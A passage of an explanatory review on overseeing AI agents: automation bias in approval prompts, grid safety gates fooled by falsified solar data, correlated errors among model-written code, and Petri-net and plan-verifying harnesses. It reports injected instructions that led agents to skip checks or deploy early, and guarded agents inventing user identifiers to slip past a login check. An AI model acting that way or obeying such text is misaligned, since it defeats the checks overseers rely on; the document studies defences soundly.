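A doctor and an AI can independently make the same mistake on a hard case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allowed for this by recording what the AI would have suggested to doctors who worked without it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they received the suggestion and 19 of 47 (40%) if they did not. The difference points towards automation bias but was not statistically significant, and much of the agreement would evidently have occurred anyway.

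In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended manoeuvres. They did not follow it blindly, but they accepted 57% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 75% of its correct ones. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they accepted the wrong ones, so an explanation in the approval prompt may not stop operators from approving bad advice.

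The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An approval prompt also makes accepting easier than checking, since the operator can accept a proposal with a click but has to open another screen to check it.

Such experiments may exaggerate the danger for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. The bias was much weaker when it did appear among experts on realistic tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy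 at West Point with the general public on an identification task. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, it found that the West Point group's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower.

Control room operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so the laboratory figures may well be too pessimistic for them, but there is little direct evidence. Viebahn and colleagues tested TenneT's tool, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines, with all eight senior operators who use it. All eight completed the 11 steps, some with help, and rated their trust in AI at a moderate 69 out of 100. The test included no poor advice, so it could not measure whether the operators would reject it.

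*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied 92 participants, most of them engineering students, running a simulated chemical plant in four groups with different kinds of support. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, participants whose alarms were prioritised let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm less often than those with the unfiltered list. In the two quieter scenarios, prioritising alarms did not significantly change error rates. This suggests that safety depends on how many demands an operator faces, as well as on the quality of each one.

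The study closest to the Greek assistant's errors, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), concerns programmers. In it, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults and remained confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem. A simulation with one line missing has a similar silent fault, since it runs normally and returns genuine numbers, and the only clue is a missing line number.

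### The approval step under load

Combining the 5% of faulty proposals in the Greek test with the radiologists' success rates when given wrong suggestions provides a rough estimate of what approval adds. Among 1,000 proposals, 50 would be faulty, and all 50 would go ahead without approval. A reviewer who performed like the very experienced radiologists would let about 27 through, and one who performed like the inexperienced group would let through about 40. Checking switching plans is different from reading mammograms, and real operators may do much better. But even the weaker reviewer would stop about ten errors, so approval is worth having. A safety case should treat approval as a check that catches a measured share of errors, but nobody has yet measured that share for grid operators.

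Besides catching errors, mandatory approval lets operators use information missing from the data, such as when a repair crew has just phoned to say it is running late. It also keeps switching decisions with the certified operators who already make them, which makes clear who is responsible. Because the Greek assistant accepts approval only through its own prompt, an attacker who has fooled the language model still has to fool the operator.

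However, an approval step can become a formality. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from an American energy laboratory, gives floods of 1,000 alarms an hour as one reason to build a control room assistant. If such an assistant turned 2% of those alarms into proposals, the operator would have to judge one every three minutes while handling the emergency. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed operators at TenneT and found that time pressure rises as a problem moves from tomorrow's forecast to the present. An operator therefore has the least time to check a proposal when a mistake would take effect soonest. San Francisco also had too few remote assistants when many requests arrived together, but the cars there waited, whereas an overloaded grid operator can clear the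 queue by approving proposals without checking them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce it deliberately. Operators may also check less carefully when nothing goes wrong. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, users said they checked less after a run of good results. An operator who approves 19 sound simulations for each faulty one could get into the habit of approving and carry it over to a later version that switches real equipment.

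The two cases are compatible if designers ask for approval less often and make each request easier to judge. The Singapore document describes a move towards graduated autonomy, in which the degree of supervision depends on the stakes. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive websites and refuses some tasks. Under this approach, the Greek assistant might run simulations without approval and ask for it only before actions that affect the network.

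TenneT's tool presents several strategies with evidence for and against each, instead of requiring a yes-or-no answer. The operator chooses one and arranges the switching. This takes longer than clicking to approve, which is part of the benefit, but it suits next-day planning better than emergencies. Mylonas and colleagues intend their layer to prompt for clarification whenever a request could refer to two easily confused sources. That would make some silent errors visible, and Dissanayake's participants were good at noticing visible errors.

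*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them. It also suggests rotating staff between tasks and assigning approval to people who don't benefit from granting it. Planted errors would supply the missing catch rate, but they belong in a training simulator because one that an operator missed in a live control room could do harm.

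### What the EU AI Act requires

Mylonas and colleagues base their approval rule partly on the European Union's AI Act. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. An assistant that only retrieves data and runs simulations may fall outside that category, but one that proposes switching to prevent an overload is more likely to be included.

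Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, and the Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification.

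Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in this category, so a grid company should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

The Greek assistant's log would be weak evidence of effective oversight, because the entry would be the same whether the operator studied a proposal or approved it without reading it.

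## When a grid agent and its safety check rely on the same data

An approval step like the one Mylonas and colleagues built adds little if false data mislead the agent, the checking software and the operator in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which corrupted data or records lead a gate to approve an action that actually breaks a safety limit. It measures how often this happens on a simulated local grid and tests what kind of second check prevents it.

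### Whether solar plants may export more

Solar plants raise the voltage where they feed power into a local grid. On a sunny day with little demand, the grid company may cap their output to keep the voltage below 1.05 times its nominal value, the upper limit in the American standard that Xia uses. Later, a few plants ask to export more. The agent proposes new caps, and a gate tests whether

estimated voltage now + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

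at every point on the feeder, the network of lines that supplies the area.

Both terms are calculated rather than measured directly. The company has its own sensors at only a few points, so a program called a state estimator works out the voltages everywhere else. It calculates the voltages that best fit the company's sensor readings, the demand forecasts and the readings that each solar plant sends through its manufacturer's or manager's cloud service. The predicted rise comes from a digital twin, which depends on records of the lines' routes and resistance and the equipment's settings. The agent and the gate use the same estimate and the same records.

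State estimators test for bad data by looking for readings that don't fit the rest. These tests work well where several sensors cover the same spot. On a local grid, a solar plant's report may be nearly the only information about its surroundings, so there is little to check it against.

Suppose the estimate at one connection point is 1.035 and the twin predicts a rise of 0.012. The sum is 1.047, so the gate approves the request. The agent reached the same answer from the same two numbers. A nearby smart meter, which reports over a separate channel, reads 1.041. Adding the predicted rise to that reading gives 1.053, so the request should fail.

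Comparing the meter reading with the estimate might not have raised an alarm. They differ by 0.006, and the meters in Xia's simulation have a typical error of about 0.003, so a gap that large sometimes occurs by chance. The better test is to run the safety calculation with the meter reading instead of the estimate.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks each miss 2% of unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 2% of the unsafe actions that the first missed, so both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of all unsafe actions. Out of 10,000 unsafe actions, four get through. If the checks always fail on the same actions, 200 get through, as many as with one check.

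Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and process industries often assume that a fraction β of each component's failures has a shared cause. With β = 10%, the two checks jointly miss 0.1 × 2% + (0.9 × 2%)² ≈ 0.23%, nearly six times the figure for independent checks. Most of that comes from the shared tenth. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, likewise concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. (For the care robot's three stages, which all had to succeed, shared failures had the opposite effect.)

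The classic evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But on 1,255 tests more than one program failed, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

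Some students made the same mistake without copying from one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They also warn that their result concerns one small program, and that several versions may still be better than one.

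Coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents wrote in three languages. On 429 tests, more than one program failed, compared with 115 tests expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs had used the wrong kind of circle in the same geometric step. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

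*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among LLM-generated versions of a program on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions achieved 43% to 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all the versions came from a single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A second language model that reviews the first one's plans is therefore a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests.

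All these experiments gave the programs correct inputs. Different software gives less protection against a false measurement, because two correct programs written independently would still both add 0.012 to 1.035 and get the same wrong answer.

### TwinGridShield and optimistic line ratings

Wrong records can cause a safety gate to fail even without an attacker. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) presents a gate that tries each proposed action on a digital twin of the grid and releases it only if no line is overloaded, no area is cut off and several other limits hold. The tests used a 14-node network and a random generator in place of the language model. In 500 trials that represented attacks, the generator proposed 421 unsafe actions. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield blocked them all.

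However, the same twin also determined which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy therefore treats the result as proof that the program follows its own rules, and ran another experiment in which the twin no longer matched the grid. When every line could carry 20% less than its recorded limit, the gate accepted 30.09% of the unsafe actions. For a line with a recorded limit of 100 megawatts and a real limit of 80, it would approve an action that raised the flow to 90. Even when the recorded limits were only 5% too high, the gate accepted 10.24% of the unsafe actions.

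Errors of up to 20% in the measured loads did less damage than the optimistic ratings, and the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. The load errors went in both directions and partly cancelled out, whereas the optimistic ratings all erred in the same direction. Rafy recommends safety margins, up-to-date measurements and accurate equipment limits. Margins can absorb an error of known size, but Xia's experiments show that they work poorly against deliberately falsified data.

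### 1,654 requests near the limit

Xia simulated a standard 123-node test feeder with 26 added solar plants. The agent and the gates used a separate twin that Xia built from records, while a hidden evaluator used the true grid to determine what each action would do. All 1,654 requests would bring the highest voltage close to the limit, to between 1.04 and 1.0495 for safe requests and between 1.0505 and 1.065 for unsafe ones.

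With unfalsified data, the ordinary gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Xia then falsified the readings from the solar plants. The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, including 83% of those that would exceed the limit by more than half a percent, and its tests for bad data did not flag the readings. The 95% figure is based on 147 unsafe requests, because the other cases tested unfalsified data and other kinds of error.

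The 95% figure applies to an attacker who controls the readings from every solar plant and knows the company's model of the grid. An attacker who controlled only the readings from the plants making the request got 39% of unsafe requests past the same gate. Xia notes that security researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major solar suppliers in 2025. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, attackers cut communication between at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and their grid operators on 29 December 2025. Generation continued, and the attackers destroyed equipment rather than falsifying readings, but they reached the devices that report to the grid operators.

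Xia's independent check adds three steps to the ordinary gate:

- It reads four smart meters at the points where the twin predicts the largest rise.
- It adds the predicted rise to each reading and refuses the request if any sum exceeds 1.05.
- It carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial, and refuses the rest if the voltage doesn't respond as predicted.

Refused requests go to a human operator, together with the reason. With this check, 3.1% of unsafe requests got through, and none exceeded the limit by more than half a percent. The table compares the check with simpler alternatives.

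| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified readings | Safe requests refused, honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Safety calculation repeated with new readings from the solar plants | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent check | 3.1% | 22% |

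With a wider margin of 1%, the check refused every safe request in the experiment because they all ended within 1% of the limit. An attacker who knows the margin can still falsify the readings far enough to get past it. Asking the solar plants again produced more false answers. Comparing smart meter readings with the estimate missed many attacks because the shift an attack caused was often small enough to look like meter error.

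The choice of meters also mattered. When the check, without its trial step, picked the points with the highest estimated voltage instead of the largest predicted rise, its misses under attack rose from 3.2% to 15%. The false readings had lowered the estimate at the dangerous points, so the check picked other points.

The independent check's main drawback is that it refuses 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. Most of these refusals occur very close to the limit. Without the trial step, the check refused 56% of safe requests that ended within a quarter of a percent of the limit, but only 1% of those that ended at least three quarters of a percent away. Adding meters catches more attacks but also causes more refusals, because each meter is another chance for a reading to be slightly too high. With one meter, 19% of unsafe requests got through and the check refused 11%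 of safe ones. With sixteen, those rates were 0.2% and 37%. More accurate meters lower both rates.

### The same meters inside the estimator

A grid engineer might prefer to give the four meter readings to the state estimator, which is designed to combine measurements. Xia compared this design with the independent check, tuning both to refuse the same share of safe requests. Under falsified readings, the gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests when the estimator used the meters, while the independent check, again without its trial step, approved 8.4%.

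The estimator balances all its inputs, and the false readings outnumber the four genuine ones. In a typical case, adding the meters corrected only about 16% of the false shift. In the earlier example, this correction would move the estimate from 1.035 to 1.036 and the predicted result to 1.048, which the gate would still approve. The independent check refuses the request if even one reading is high.

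The estimator can do much better if engineers set it to give the solar plants' readings very little weight. Unsafe approvals then fell to 10.4%, not significantly different from the rate with the independent check. But the engineers must know in advance which source to distrust and must retune the tests for bad data. This setup did better than the independent check when only the requesting plants sent false readings, because the other plants' correct readings were still useful.

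### When the records are wrong

Local grids deliver power over three conductors, or phases, each with its own voltage, and a small solar plant usually connects to one of them. If the records put the plant on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase too. In Xia's simulation, one such mistake led the ordinary gate to approve 42% of unsafe requests, and the independent check still approved 12%. The check uses the same records to identify each smart meter's phase, so the meters aren't fully independent of this error. The trial step helps because it tests how the grid actually responds, and without it the check approved 28% of unsafe requests.

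Wrong phase labels are common. In *Spectral Clustering for Customer Phase Identification Using AMI Voltage Timeseries* (2019), Blakely, Reno and Feng compared an American utility's records with patterns in its customers' voltage readings. They predicted that the utility's labels were wrong for about 9% of customers on one feeder and, by the counts they give, about 18% on each of two others. The utility had already spent extra effort on the first feeder's records. In simulations of a different grid, *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) found that wrong phase labels harmed voltage estimates more than errors in the lines' electrical properties did.

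Other wrong records caused fewer unsafe approvals. When a line's impedance, its opposition to current, was 60% higher than recorded, the ordinary gate approved 24% of unsafe requests and the independent check approved 10%. Large errors were easier to detect. When the records had a switch in the wrong position, the tests for bad data blocked every request, safe or unsafe, until someone corrected the records.

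Whether a source counts as independent depends on the fault. For example, a smart meter is independent of a hacked solar cloud service but not of a wrong phase label. When the records are wrong but nobody has falsified anything, the solar plants' own readings are nearly as useful as the smart meters'.

### Attacks designed for the independent check

The attacks behind the 3.1% targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker choose an attack for each gate, knowing its rules and which meters it would read. On new cases, the independent check at first approved 87% of unsafe requests. The smart meter readings were accurate, but the check also uses the predicted rise, which the twin calculated partly from the solar plants' data. In the earlier example, the meter corrects the 1.035 but not the predicted rise of 0.012. If false data reduced that rise to 0.005, the sum would be 1.046 and the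 check would approve the request.

Xia blocked this attack route by calculating the rise from the caps the company had set, which the attacker can't change. The best attack in the search then got 20% of unsafe requests past the independent check and 78% past the gate whose estimator includes the meters. Of the requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percent, 1.7% got past the independent check and 43% past the other gate.

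A more inventive attacker might exceed the 20%, because this one picked from a fixed set of 18 candidate attacks per case. Xia had also predicted that at least 90% of the attacks would change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range. To claim independence, engineers need to trace the source of every number in the safety calculation, including those that the gate calculates itself.

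### What one simulated feeder can show

The simulation covers only one feeder, but that is enough to provide a counterexample showing that agreement between an agent and its gate doesn't guarantee safety. The comparison of the gates is also fair, because they checked the same requests and, where they used smart meters, received the same readings. The main result is explained by the fact that an estimator shifts its estimate to partly fit false data, while a direct check doesn't. This explanation should apply to other feeders that have few sensors.

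The percentages may not apply elsewhere. All the near-limit requests arose in one part of the feeder, which contains half the solar capacity. They were also deliberately difficult. Xia expects the independent check to refuse almost no requests that are further from the limit, so it could refuse far fewer than 22% of a utility's safe requests.

Other simplifications make the check look better than it might be in practice. The simulation treats each decision as a snapshot, but a smart meter can take minutes to return a reading, and passing clouds may change solar output in that time. Xia also assumes that the attacker can't alter the smart meters. A utility could learn more by running the check alongside its current procedure for a year, without letting it block anything, and comparing its results with the voltages that follow. That would show how often the check would refuse an action and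 expose incorrect records, though it would reveal little about attacks unless one happened.

### What the Claude models checked

In most of the experiments, the source of the requests made no difference. Xia also ran trials in which three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, made the decisions. The models could consult the estimate and the twin, read smart meters and carry out a trial step before approving, reducing, refusing or escalating a request.

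Contrary to Xia's expectation, the models did not fail as the ordinary gate had. With no gate and no instruction to verify anything, they read smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings broke the voltage limit, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate broke it every time. The models' caution meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the extra power requested in safe cases, mainly because they often approved less than the plants had asked for. The simple script backed by the independent check released 96%.

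This habit weakened when Xia added one sentence to the data that appeared to come from the company that manages the solar plants and said that verification was not required. Haiku then approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the requesting plants and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. When Xia applied the independent check to the same decisions, it blocked all three approvals.

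In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could use the independent check as a tool. In half the runs using it was optional, and in the other half the grid accepted only approvals that the check had confirmed. Making the check compulsory raised Haiku's use from 93% to 99.7% of runs, while Sonnet used it every time in both halves. Violations did not fall: out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the check was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could explain both differences.

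Requiring the models to use the check didn't help because they were already using it, and nearly all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly confirmed. Most involved wrong phase labels and a trial step of only a quarter of the request. The check confirmed 44 of 135 unsafe proposals from the models after a quarter step, but only 1 of 119 after a half step. A larger trial step reveals more about the grid, but it could itself push the voltage over the limit if the records are wrong.

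Making the check compulsory matters for an agent that would otherwise skip it. A script that never used the check caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although the script then couldn't release any power. The compulsory check reduced the safe power release by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, but neither difference was significant. That reduction is small enough to be worth accepting for a company that may later replace the model, or that can't rule out a note persuading the model not to check.

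## Software agents that share approvals and locks

Xia's check compares each request with the state of the grid at that moment. If several agents act at once, their requests can pass this check individually and still do damage together. Suppose a power line has 10 megawatts of spare capacity and two agents each request to connect an 8-megawatt load. If both read the spare capacity before either connects its load, both correctly find enough room and commit, overloading the line by 6 megawatts. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which steps from separate processes run.

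Software teams face the same problem when agents release new versions of a program. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, describe a release agent. It plans a patch, puts it through tests and a security scan, asks a person to approve it and then deploys it. If other agents work alongside it, several things can go wrong:

- The agent deploys before the scan ends, perhaps because an instruction hidden in a bug report tells it to deploy immediately.
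- The agent uses one approval twice, so a patch that nobody has reviewed follows the approved one.
- Two agents hold the lock on the same deployment slot, which only one may use at a time, and overwrite each other's work.

In these cases, the agents may have permission for every call they make. Access control determines who may deploy, and a content filter checks for suspicious messages, but neither tracks which actions have happened or which approvals those actions have used up.

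### Why testing cannot cover the orderings

Two agents with ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, because choosing which 10 of the 20 positions belong to one agent determines the whole order. Testing them all at one per minute would take about four months. Three such agents can interleave in 30!/(10!)³ ways, or about 5.6 trillion, which would take 176 years to test at a thousand per second.

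Testing a sample of orderings may miss a dangerous one that depends on rare timing. Suppose an agent checks that an approval is unused and marks it as used 10 milliseconds later. If two agents do this at random moments in the same hour, the chance that both find the approval unused is about 1 in 180,000. A thousand test runs would almost certainly miss the fault, but a company with a thousand such pairs of agents a day would encounter it about twice a year. It could happen much more often if both agents start when the approval arrives.

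However, many orderings lead to the same situation. Two agents with ten steps each have only 11 × 11 = 121 combined positions, and three have 1,331. A program can examine every position and every possible next step, as long as the safety of the next step depends only on the present situation. Shared resources add more situations, which a Petri net can describe compactly.

### A Petri net for one lock

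A Petri net consists of places, marks and transitions. A place stands for a condition or a resource and holds zero or more marks. A transition stands for an action and can occur only if its input places hold enough marks. When it occurs, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. Textbooks call the marks tokens, but Gu and Zhu avoid that word because language models also process text in units called tokens. The number of marks in each place, called the marking, describes the current situation.

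Suppose agents A and B share a deployment slot. Each has a place for "waiting", which starts with one mark, and an empty place for "deploying". When A acquires the slot, its mark moves from "waiting" to "deploying", and when A releases the slot, the mark moves back. B works the same way. Nothing yet prevents both agents from deploying at once, so the net needs a rule:

acquisitions − releases ≤ 1

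A standard method turns a counting rule like this into one extra place, called a monitor place, which starts with as many marks as the number on the right of the rule. Actions with a plus sign take a mark from it, and actions with a minus sign return one. For the lock, the monitor place is "slot free" and starts with one mark.

| Event | Slot free | A deploying | B deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
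| A acquires the slot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B requests the slot and gets a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A releases the slot | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B acquires the slot | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, because each acquisition or release only moves a mark from one of these columns to another. If both agents were deploying, the row would add up to at least 2, so no ordering of acquisitions and releases can lead to that state. The same proof works for any number of agents. B also can't release A's lock, because B's release requires a mark in "B deploying".

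The power line needs a monitor place with ten marks, one per megawatt. The first commitment takes eight, and the second fails because only two are left. To avoid a race condition in the monitor itself, the software must check for the marks and remove them in one operation, and handle one request at a time.

Approvals work similarly. A reviewer's approval adds a mark and a deployment removes it, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. Gu and Zhu call an approval used up this way "spent", and the Greek control-room assistant's single-use tokens are also spent. If the deployment only checks for the mark and leaves it in place, one approval permits any number of deployments. A database field set to "approved" has the same weakness. A mark can carry a digest, a short code computed from the patch, so that nobody can use one patch's approval for another. In the net, the approval request requires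 marks from both the tests and the scan, so the agent cannot deploy before the scan ends.

### Uncontrollable events and deadlock

Gu and Zhu's harness is a gate that refuses any proposed action for which the net lacks the marks. It can refuse the agent's own calls, but not a test result, a reviewer's decision or an incident. These are uncontrollable events, and they can turn a safe situation into an unsafe one. The harness therefore also contains a supervisor, a table of permitted actions for each marking, which a program calculates in advance:

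1. List all reachable markings and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one.
3. Remove every marking from which the workflow can no longer finish.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The supervisor permits an action only if it leads to a marking that remains.

Removing markings from which the workflow cannot finish prevents deadlock, in which agents wait for one another forever. Suppose A locks the code repository and then needs the deployment slot, while B locks the slot and then needs the repository. Neither can continue, although both have obeyed the locks. The supervisor avoids this by not letting B lock the slot while A holds the repository. Agents can also deadlock without locks. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes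 one agent that delegates a task to another, which delegates it back.

Gu and Zhu adapt a theorem from 1980s control theory to show that, if the starting marking remains after this calculation, the supervisor is safe, always leaves a way to finish, and permits every action that any other supervisor with those two properties would permit. Otherwise, no supervisor can be safe and always leave a way to finish.

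The calculation for the release agent revealed a flaw in the deployment process. An incident can freeze all releases, and no release may go live during a freeze. In the simpler version of the process, a rollout goes live automatically once it has started. An incident could always occur in between, so a safe supervisor can never let a rollout start. Gu and Zhu fixed this by adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor can refuse. The net then has 32 reachable markings, of which 30 remain, and the agent can deploy.

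### The least intrusive supervisor

A language model may try again after a refusal, and each attempt requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu therefore measure a supervisor's intrusiveness by the expected number of refusals or calls. The least intrusive supervisor is the safe one with the lowest expected number, and it may permit less than other safe supervisors.

Suppose an agent can either finish a task directly or first open a page that contains a hidden instruction to do something forbidden. Opening the page is harmless in itself, so the most permissive supervisor allows it. If the agent proposes opening the page half the time, and 99% of its proposals after reading it are forbidden, this supervisor refuses an average of 99 proposals per visit, or 49.5 per task. A stricter supervisor that blocks the page refuses an average of one proposal per task.

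In their main theorem, Gu and Zhu prove that, for a given model of how the agent makes proposals, one of the least intrusive supervisors permits at least as much as all the others. This supervisor refuses an otherwise safe action exactly when permitting it would lead to more intrusion in the long run than refusing it. In the release workflow, the tests and the scan can run in either order. If the probability that the agent demands deployment after the tests but before the scan is above 43/60 (about 72%), the supervisor makes the scan run first. At a probability of 90%, this avoids about three refusals per release.

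If the model of the agent is wrong, the supervisor is still safe, because it only removes actions from a set that is already safe. But the agent may need many more calls. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, a bad estimate raises the expected number from 2 to 100. The theorem also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next. A real language model may try a different approach, repeat itself or give up, so the predicted reduction in calls is less certain than the safety guarantee.

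### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu also prove that a supervisor's safety on the net carries over to the real software if four assumptions hold. Each is necessary, as their examples show:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The initial marking matches reality | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each real action or event changes the net correctly | The harness treats the deletion of the live database as the deletion of a test copy |
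| The forbidden markings cover every unsafe situation | A leaked password doesn't count as unsafe |
| Every consequential action goes through the harness, and every outside event reaches it | The agent deploys from a command line, or the harness never hears of an incident |

Engineers can prevent the agent from bypassing the harness by isolating it and withholding the necessary passwords. Isolation can't ensure that incidents are reported promptly, so Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check whether a freeze is in force before each release. They think translating the agent's calls into transitions is the part most prone to error.

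Gu and Zhu tested the harness with a script instead of a language model. The script followed the release workflow, but 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate action two steps early. Injected instructions also made it request immediate deployment, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 50% across settings. In 10,000 runs at each setting, the harness allowed no unapproved deployments, and every run finished. It refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature proposals per run. Gu and Zhu also simulated filters that missed 10% or 30% of the injected instructions. Even with no injections, about 15% of the runs with these filters ended in an unapproved deployment, because a legitimate request that comes too early contains nothing suspicious.

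The harness's perfect score follows from its design, since a deployment can't occur without an approval mark. The test included no competing agents or incidents, so it did not cover the parts of the method that handle them.

The net also does not represent the contents of an action, so an approved deployment can contain a backdoor, and a permitted email can send a password to an attacker. A reviewer's approval of malicious code counts the same as any other approval. Gu and Zhu leave these dangers to tests, human review and a separate check on each call's contents, which they do not analyse.

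### Soteria: a new plan for each task

A Petri net suits a workflow that engineers can write down in advance. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes a new plan for each task, and a program verifier checks the plan before the agent acts. The plan is a graph of steps, with conditions that determine which step comes next. The verifier checks that every tool call gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels an airline booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The planner then gets an explanation and can try again, up to eight times.

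While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the rules and the record of earlier calls. The agent may depart from the plan but not from the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward. Blocking alone may not be enough. In a study reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), guards stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past a login check.

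When He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models, they recorded no rule violations. With the alternatives, at least 7% of tasks in every test had violations. The table shows the share of tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

| Tasks | No guard, violations ignored | No guard, no violations | Best other guard, no violations | Soteria, no violations |
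|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

In customer service, the plans helped the agent finish tasks it would otherwise have abandoned or handed to a person. With files and documents, obeying the rules meant that Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded agent, if completions that broke the rules are counted.

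Most of the reduction in violations on the airline tasks came from the monitor. Verifying the plans alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. The benefit of planning is less certain for smaller models. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks without violations, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, which monitors without a verified plan. The confidence intervals overlapped.

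Soteria checks the record of one agent, so its rules can miss conflicts between agents. One airline rule limits a gift card payment to the balance found in an earlier lookup. Two agents could each find $100 on the same card and each spend $80. A single agent could also spend $80 twice after one lookup, because the rule doesn't subtract the first payment from the balance. The booking system would have to reject the second payment. A Petri net would give the card 100 marks, and the first payment would use 80 of them, leaving too few for the second.

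### Who writes the rules and how errors come to light

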